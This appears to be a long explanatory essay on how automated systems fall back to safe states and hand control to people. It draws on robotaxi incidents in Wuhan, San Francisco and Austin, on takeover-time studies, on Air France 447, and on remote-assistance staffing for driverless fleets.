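At ten steps, each fallback used alone kept the robot within its limit in every intervention, 86 in total across the two. With both available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* traces these failures to moments when the faster fallback took over during a recovery. The numbers are small, but they suggest that engineers who add a second fallback need to test the switch between the two as carefully as the fallbacks themselves.

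A neural network trained to imitate a human driver was the primary controller in only three reported runs, on an outdoor course. In these runs, the monitor looked 12 steps ahead and the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path. This is encouraging, but the network was already driving fairly well, and the much harder tests, with reversed steering, used a conventional controller. The 11-metre result is probably the study's most useful for AI, because the robot left the path even though the proof was correct for its model.

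### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). According to AP (2026), a preliminary police investigation found that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 cars and that nobody was injured. Some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out.

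One passenger saw an on-screen message saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Another, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes Lu's account of repeated unanswered calls to customer service and, after half an hour, an automated message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars.

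The police never said publicly what kind of malfunction it was, and no detailed official finding seems to have followed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers rather than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop". Baidu had still not commented on the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* appeared in April. By July, 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that a lost cloud connection had triggered the cars' minimal-risk rule, but it named no source.

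A lost connection is the most plausible explanation, but it has not been established. Lu's account gives it some support. The car pulled off the main carriageway after the emergency-call system finally responded, so it apparently could still drive. If so, the software stopped the car in the lane even though the car was able to leave it, and the stop fell short even of what the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposed calling the *attainable* minimal risk condition.

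The fallback may therefore have worked as its designers intended. A rule such as "if the connection is lost, stop" is simple, deterministic and easy to verify. It is also sensible when one car loses its connection for a minute on a quiet street, but on a ring road it leaves passengers in the path of fast traffic. Regulators froze new permits for several months. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that permits resumed in July. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended then, 100 days after the stoppage.

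### The Cruise accident

A robotaxi made the opposite mistake in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before stopping again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

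Cruise's recall report to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the second movement. Cruise designed the software to move the car out of traffic after many kinds of collision, to avoid a further crash and keep the road clear. A collision-detection component wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, for which the rule was to pull over.

Cruise also commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mainly into whether the company had misled regulators about the dragging. The engineering firm Exponent contributed a technical analysis, which found that the woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras, but the software failed to keep track of her. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

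A proof of the pull-over manoeuvre would not have prevented this. The car could have followed a perfect path to the kerb, at a safe speed and clear of other traffic, and still have dragged her. The designers had assumed that a car able to drive after a collision is safer at the kerb than in the lane. This is usually true, but not when someone is under the car. The software also relied on its perception system to tell the two cases apart, immediately after that system had interpreted the collision incorrectly.

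Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a collision of this kind. That would clearly have been right in the San Francisco accident, but staying in place is also what stranded the passengers in Wuhan, where the cars should probably have moved. No single end state would therefore have been safe in both cities.

### The same rule in every car

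Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a flaw in how it decides where to stop affects all of them, whereas a human driver's misjudgment affects one car. Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. An ordinary driver would never cover that distance, but if each of Cruise's 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks.

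Cars running identical software fail at the same time only if something triggers a shared flaw in all of them at once, such as a server failure, a bad update or a citywide power cut like the one that stopped many Waymo cars in San Francisco in December 2025. All of Cruise's cars had the same flaw, but it was triggered in only one of them, when a person was underneath the car.

Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis, and each loses its connection on one evening in 500. If the failures are independent, one car stops per evening on average, and the chance that 100 stop on the same evening is practically zero. If the cars all depend on a server that fails on one evening in 500, all 500 stop when it fails. The average is still one car per evening, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the difference.

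Testing one car at a time can't reveal this problem either. An in-lane stop might pass every test on a closed track, because the other 499 cars aren't there to block the next road. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback against the loss of anything the cars share. They can also make the cars share less, for example by installing an update on a few cars first or dividing the fleet between separate servers.

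### Choosing among several fallbacks

One way to avoid relying on a single safe state is an ordered list of fallbacks, often called a ladder. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose one for robots whose learned controllers suggest several possible actions at a time. A learned model ranks the suggestions, and a rule-based filter removes any that would break a safety limit. If none is left, the robot goes through four steps:

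1. It brakes to a stop, using a manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.
2. It backs up to the last position from which it had an acceptable action.
3. It searches again, with more suggestions and a shorter planning horizon.
4. It asks a person to operate it remotely.

In 600 simulated episodes, the full system's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the rule-based filter alone. The learned ranking made the robot more useful, while the safety limits depended only on the rules. Zhong and colleagues also ask developers to publish how often a robot uses each step, because a robot can avoid every collision by stopping all the time. These figures would be useful for robotaxis too.

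The first step assumes that a stop is always available and safe. For a robot arm in a workshop, it usually is, but for a car it is the same assumption that apparently failed in Wuhan. A ladder for a robotaxi might look more like this:

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a car park or side street | Nearly everything except the connection | The fault gets worse on the way |
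| Pull over to the shoulder | Steering, brakes, a view to the side | Hitting someone beside or under the car |
| Brake in the lane with hazard lights on | Brakes, lights | A crash from behind, blocked traffic |
| Stay still after stopping | Parking brake | Stranded passengers, blocked traffic |

The car also needs a rule for where to start. It should start at the top if it has lost only its connection, but at the bottom if it has hit something it can't identify, even if every component still works. This rule makes the fallback more complex, and the choice can be wrong, as it was in San Francisco. Engineers can reduce these problems by basing the choice on simple signals. A contact sensor that detects that something hit the car is easier to trust than a neural network that identifies what it was.

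Reaching the upper steps after a serious fault requires spare equipment. Waymo, for example, describes a second onboard computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, along with backup steering and brakes. The backup doesn't have to work for long. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the car needs two minutes to reach a safe place, the chance that it fails on the way is about one in 300,000. This holds only if the backup was working at the start, so the car has to test it regularly, and only if the two computers don't fail for the same reason. A second computer wouldn't help, for example, if both were programmed to stop when the connection was lost.

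In automated insulin systems for people with type 1 diabetes, a controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. The artificial pancreas that Phan and colleagues simulated used a simple fallback, which was to switch the pump off. This protects against low glucose from too much insulin, which can kill within hours. But it is safe only for a short time, because a person who gets no insulin at all can become dangerously ill in less than a day.

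OpenAPS, an open-source design for automated insulin delivery, falls back on a background rate that the user and their doctor choose in advance. The pump can deliver this rate without the controller, which may only make temporary changes to it. Each change lasts at most about half an hour unless the controller renews it. If the controller crashes or loses its connection, the last change expires and the pump returns to the preset rate.

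Suppose an insulin pump's preset rate is 0.8 units an hour, and the controller raises delivery to 2 units an hour just before it fails. If the pump returns to the preset rate after half an hour, it will have delivered 0.6 units too many. For a person whose glucose falls by 3 millimoles per litre with each unit, that excess causes a fall of 1.8 millimoles per litre, which is unpleasant but usually manageable. If the higher rate had continued through an eight-hour night, the excess would have been 9.6 units, which could be fatal. If the pump had stopped for the night instead, the person would have missed 6.4 units.

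Returning to the preset dose assumes that this dose is safe, just as stopping in the lane assumes that a stopped car is safe. The assumption can be wrong if the person has just exercised and their glucose is already falling, but the user has tested it on many ordinary days. The fallback also doesn't require a message to reach the pump at the moment of failure, because the temporary order expires by itself. A robotaxi's permission to carry passengers could similarly expire after a few minutes without contact, and its preset response would be to drive to the nearest safe place and park.

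## When should control pass to a person, and how long does that take?

Control should pass to a person only if that person has enough time, information and skill to do better than the rule-based fallback. If any of these is missing, the fallback should act first and the person should decide what happens afterwards.

The driver of the car blinded by spray may have information that the fallback lacks but no time to use it. A passenger in the back seat might have both the time and the information, but has no steering wheel and may not know how to drive.

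The Cruise car in San Francisco had already stopped before it dragged the woman underneath it, and it didn't have to move again immediately. A person who looked at the camera's view of her legs during that stop could have prevented the dragging. Using the fallback first and asking a person afterwards works well here because, once the car has stopped, the person can take minutes over a decision that would otherwise have to be made in seconds.

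### Keeping the fallback ready

Control should pass to a person only if that person is likely to do better than the fallback, which is a lower standard than being reliable. Suppose a fallback brings a car to a safe stop in 98% of cases. Drivers who respond in time handle 99% of cases safely, but 5% of drivers don't respond in time. If the system gives up control when the warning period ends, at best 94% of cases end well, which is worse than using the fallback alone. If the fallback takes over when drivers don't respond, the figure rises to about 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a hand-over should add to a fallback instead of replacing it.

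A car keeps moving while it waits for the driver to take over. At 30 metres per second, it covers 300 metres during a ten-second warning and then needs another 90 metres to stop. It therefore has to detect a problem 390 metres ahead to give the driver the full ten seconds and still be able to stop if there is no response. That is easy for the end of a mapped motorway section, because the car can warn the driver minutes in advance. It is much harder for a stationary lorry beyond a bend, and impossible for a sensor that fails without warning.

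The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew similar distinctions for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If the process can safely be left alone for several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and act. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs an automatic response. If no reliable automatic response is possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built.

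Between these cases, Bainbridge thought that operators could "buy time" with responses practised until almost automatic, but only if they rehearsed often on a realistic simulator. A Level 3 car falls into this middle group because it can't be left alone for several minutes in moving traffic, but its owner has probably never rehearsed a takeover.

### How quickly drivers respond

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Many researchers count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79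 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 82 metres in 2.72 seconds and almost 600 metres in 19.79 seconds.

Much of this range reflects how long the drivers were given. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, while participants in another experiment, who had to brake for a red stop sign, averaged 0.87 seconds. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking the wheel, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care and doesn't show how quickly the same driver could have acted.

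Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone* | −1.41 s |

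*Five or fewer studies.

Because practice affects takeover times, the data may not reflect ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had recently done one, whereas a real driver might go months between requests. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly out of caution even though their reactions are slower.

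Only five of the studies used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, compares the 2.72-second mean with records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, which average 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the traffic, whereas many of the simulator participants were reading or watching a film. The comparison therefore does not show that ordinary drivers take over faster on the road than in a simulator.

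### The slow responses

The average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Takeover times are skewed because they can't fall below zero, while some drivers take several times longer than average.

In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, by Li, Blythe, Guo and Namdeo (2018), older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. How many of them would need more than ten seconds? The answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has the long right-hand tail that researchers observe. Its two parameters follow from the mean *m* and standard deviation *s*:

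σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 1.383

Ten seconds has a logarithm of 2.303, which is (2.303 − 1.383)/0.407 = 2.26 standard deviations above the centre. About 1.2% of drivers would be slower than that. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.1%, and the two assumptions diverge further as the limit rises:

| Time since the request | Not yet responded, log-normal | Not yet responded, bell curve |
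|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% | 36% |
| 7 s | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 0.0000003% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fitted the 520 averages better than a bell curve did, but this does not show that it fits individual drivers. The older readers' situation was also not urgent, so some of those who took ten seconds could have been quicker.

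Other errors go in the opposite direction. Studies often leave out participants who never respond, and a curve fitted to data from alert volunteers cannot predict how often a driver will be asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget.

### What a time budget has to cover

A driver's first input, such as touching the brake, only starts a takeover. The driver still has to notice the car in the next lane, decide whether to stop or steer round the obstacle, and then do it. Liang and colleagues therefore split the time budget into the takeover time, which ends at the first input, and the *takeover buffer*, which is the time left after it. In the experiments they compared, researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover time took up 2.65 seconds of the recommended budget and the buffer took up 6 seconds.

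Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested the common choice of giving drivers seven seconds to take over. In a simulator, 57 drivers travelling at 100 km/h had to steer round a crash in their lane. In denser traffic, they braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt that they had less time. A memory task during the automated drive had smaller effects. It also brought drivers closer to a collision, but didn't make them brake significantly harder.

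Drivers did best with a buffer of about five to six seconds. But every request came seven seconds before the obstacle, so the drivers with that much buffer were those who had responded within one or two seconds. They may have done well partly because they were more alert or more skilled. To separate the effect of the buffer from that of alertness or skill, researchers would have to vary the warning time.

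Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers ten seconds to take over, a figure that also appears in regulations. If drivers need roughly five of those seconds to finish the manoeuvre comfortably after their first input, only five remain for that input. By the log-normal calculation, 29% of the older readers would not have responded after five seconds, so the share of drivers with too little time to finish the manoeuvre comfortably could be far larger than 1.2%.

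Longer warnings have drawbacks too. Drivers who get a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, levelling off and then slowly getting worse. They have not measured this curve. The evidence for the improvement is good, since drivers with very short budgets brake and steer violently. The later decline has more to do with comfort and efficiency than with crashes, and the point where it begins varies. In an experiment by Yin and Pan, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

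The review proposes an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need and adds a buffer. Cameras and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can supply the data. But the known differences between groups are small compared with the differences between individuals. In a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, holding a device raises the average takeover time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds. An extra half second of warning would hardly help a driver who needs ten seconds. Driver monitoring is probably more useful for deciding whether to wait for the driver at all. If the camera shows that the driver is asleep, the car can start its fallback at once.

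### Why better automation makes hand-over harder

More time doesn't help a person who has lost the skill or has no idea what is happening. Bainbridge argued that automation tends to cause both problems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which are usually the hardest. The operator must then do these without the practice that the easy tasks used to provide.

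People who stop controlling a process by hand first lose the finer skills, such as judging when and how hard to act. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, but after months of watching a screen may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator does. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, so the task needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that knowledge.

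Understanding the current situation also takes time. Operators at manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called suddenly to an automated plant has to act without that preparation. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, so constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

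Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or else giving them simulator practice. She also proposed designing automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing fault by compensating for it. The most reliable automation may need the largest training budget, because a system that needs help once a year gives its operator almost no practice. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked for the same problems in three fields that depend on technology, three decades after Bainbridge described them.

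### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus A330 disconnected while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is the official account by BEA, the French air accident investigators.

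Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers detected inconsistent readings, handed control to the pilots and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain had left on a rest break about eight minutes earlier, so two co-pilots were in charge.

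The takeover was fast by the usual measure. The pilot flying announced almost immediately that he had the controls, and within about five seconds he had raised the nose enough to set off a brief stall warning. But his inputs were abrupt and far too large for that altitude. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the pilot kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute.

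The software had detected the problem with the airspeed readings, but the crew received no message identifying it. Instead, they saw a rapid succession of messages about its consequences, one of which gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Later, the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed was too low for the computers to accept the data, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

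They also lacked the relevant practice. The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them, but BEA found that pilots got no practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only at lower altitudes, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous months, but it included none of the messages that confused them that night. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to remedies of this kind. They argue that the human factors field's reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation can itself make problems worse.

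A simple fallback controller might have kept the aircraft flying until the crew understood the problem, by keeping the wings level and holding a suitable pitch and thrust using sensors that don't depend on airspeed. The airspeed display on the left side of the cockpit was wrong for only 29 seconds, and BEA notes that similar failures did not endanger other flights as long as speed, pitch and thrust stayed where they were. The controller would have had to look up the right pitch and thrust for the aircraft's weight and altitude rather than keep the existing settings, because the engines had just reduced power to slow the aircraft and were producing less thrust than level flight needed. This is speculation, and engineers would have to show that such a controller was safe in other failures too.

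The accident shows that a crew can take over within a few seconds and then lose control completely, because takeover time doesn't cover the difficult part that follows. It doesn't show that hand-overs usually fail. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, though many of them had also distrusted the stall warning, and none in the cases that BEA studied had applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed.

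### The withdrawal of Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz and BMW were among the few carmakers to sell cars that relied on this kind of hand-over, but both withdrew it from new models in 2026. Mercedes left its Drive Pilot system out of the revised S-Class. It told the trade publication WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation, which requires approval state by state, and the system's value to customers.

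That value was limited. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that American buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year for a system that worked on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). The German version worked at up to 95 km/h. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that too few customers found the system attractive because of its restrictions and the need to be ready to take over within seconds.

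BMW abandoned its Level 3 system for similar reasons. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, drawing on a report in the German magazine *Automobilwoche*, attributes the decision to expensive lidar sensors and a system that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The system cost €6,000, while a Level 2 package that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h costs €1,450 in another BMW model.

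None of this is evidence that the hand-overs were unsafe. Neither company gave crashes or drivers being slow to take over as a reason, and Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour. But having to take over within seconds made the product less appealing, since a driver who has to stay ready can't sleep and may not relax much.

The Level 2 replacements also depend on people to supervise them constantly, which Bainbridge would have found at least as doubtful. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, Level 2 drivers respond faster than drivers at higher levels of automation (1.62 seconds compared with 2.15), but those figures come mostly from short simulator sessions rather than long motorway journeys. Mercedes says that upgrading its new system to Level 3 will mainly require redundant steering, braking and power, which a car needs to keep itself safe while the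 driver gets ready to take over.

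## What happens when many systems ask for help at once?

A driver who takes over a Level 3 car handles only that car, but remote assistants for driverless cars share responsibility for a whole fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is enough as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 made many of them need it within the same few hours.

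### Advising a car and driving it remotely

In early 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff only give advice, and that a lorry follows the advice only if its software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a similar arrangement. Assistants don't watch particular cars. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. Software routes the question to a free assistant trained for that type of request, who might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The assistant answers within seconds on average, then returns to the pool. The car resolves most questions by itself before anyone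 answers.

Remote driving is much more sensitive to communication delays than advising a stationary car, where a fraction of a second hardly matters. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, who make up about half the total. A remote driver would see the road late, and the car would then receive the driver's command late. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 9 metres before it could respond to anything the driver saw, even if the driver reacted instantly.

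Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported on the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

Tesla was the only one of the seven to say that its staff may drive a car remotely. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). At that top speed, the car travels 1.3 metres during a total delay of 0.3 seconds. Waymo has a more limited tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

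### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut, caused by a fire at an electricity substation, affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

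According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for help rose far above the usual number and answers took longer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

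SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the effects on emergency services. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 p.m., dispatchers phoned Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew's route, and ten minutes later they were still on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that by then the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine.

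Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and evening. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because staff put emergencies before record-keeping. But it also says the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

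In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among 829 cars that drove in the affected area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both mistakenly gave the number of cars involved as more than 1,500. After more than 96% of the stops, the car continued by itself. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion, and Waymo did not say how many occurred at dark signals. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

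Tesla (2026) told the same commission that its cars had completed every ride that day. These cars used driver assistance, so each had a person at the wheel and none had to wait for a remote assistant.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety quoted by Fortune, called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo had too little capacity to answer the requests, but its software also contributed by letting cars wait in the road for an answer that might take many minutes.

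### The wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistance can also fail when an answer comes promptly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board published these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

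Waymo's car had stopped correctly for the bus, but the assistant who was supposed to make it safer caused it to break the law. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so ordinary drivers make this mistake too. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither is a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. The investigators have not yet determined the cause.

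Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. That is plausible when the advice conflicts with something the car can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. The car in Austin sent its question because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it may have had no basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any "no" to this question, but each "no" would then take twice as much staff time.

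### How a queue builds up

Requests can quickly overwhelm the staff. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a city has 800 cars and 70 assistants. Each car drives for a while, stops to ask a question, waits for the answer and drives on. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so all 70 together can answer at most 140 requests a minute.

If each car requests help after four minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up. They release 140 cars a minute, and each of these then drives for four minutes, so 4 × 140 = 560 of the 800 cars are moving at any time. The other 240 are stopped. If each car requests help after one minute, 140 are moving and 660 are stopped.

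| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Cars stopped | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 39 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 76 | 38 | 30 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 140 | 240 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 1 minute | 140 | 660 | 4 minutes 43 seconds |

The assistants can keep up as long as the cars drive for more than about 5.2 minutes between requests, and there is little warning of trouble. If the cars drive for less than that, every additional request adds to the queue. Harder questions have the same effect as more frequent ones because they take longer to answer. If each answer took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, and cars asked for help after every four minutes of driving, 660 cars would again be stopped, for nearly 19 minutes each.

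Real queues can be worse because stopped cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. Answering the second car's request doesn't get it moving if the car in front is still waiting for help. Smith also suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, which could make delays longer than the shortage of staff alone would.

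In the simple model, 70 assistants would clear a backlog of 660 requests in under five minutes once the cars stopped sending new ones. San Francisco, however, received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars that were physically stuck or still had to cross dark junctions on their way to a depot may explain part of the difference.

### Why average demand misleads

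Suppose that on a normal day each of the 800 cars asks for help once an hour. The assistants then receive about 13 requests a minute, which keep seven of them busy, so a company with 70 assistants has ten times as many as it needs on a normal day. If a blackout made each car ask for help after every minute of driving, the company would need 267 assistants to answer without a queue.

One such six-hour blackout a year would raise the year's average number of requests by less than 3%, so a manager who planned from the average would hardly notice it.

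A margin for random variation wouldn't solve this either, because a blackout gives every car the same reason to ask for help. Similarly, a shared fault probably stopped the robotaxis in Wuhan.

Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing from projected mileage and from request rates by city and time of day. It also expects staffing to change as better software reduces requests per mile. This makes sense for ordinary days, but if better software mainly eliminates routine questions, average demand could fall while peak demand did not. A company that cut staff in line with the average would then be less prepared for a blackout. Outsiders can't check the size of this risk because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

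### More staff or fewer cars

The most obvious remedy is to have more assistants available. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But in the example, 260 of the 267 assistants would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could instead call in other trained employees, but they would get little practice, the problem Bainbridge described in plant operators. Extra staff also can't help if the power cut takes down the mobile network. Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

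Taking cars off the road can work faster than adding staff. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it reduces the number of available cars when its assistants are too busy. In the four-minute example, withdrawing 200 of the 800 cars would cut the number of stopped cars from 240 to about 70, because the assistants could only just keep up with the remaining 600.

Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help it act sooner. But suspending the service deprives people of a means of transport during an emergency, and the withdrawn cars still need somewhere to go and may have to cross the same junctions to get there.

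### Answering the most urgent requests first

Answering cars in dangerous positions first makes better use of the same staff. If one request in ten comes from a car that is blocking a junction or an ambulance, this would shorten those cars' stops in the four-minute example from 103 seconds to about 30, and lengthen the others by only eight seconds. SFCTA reports that Waymo is creating such a system.

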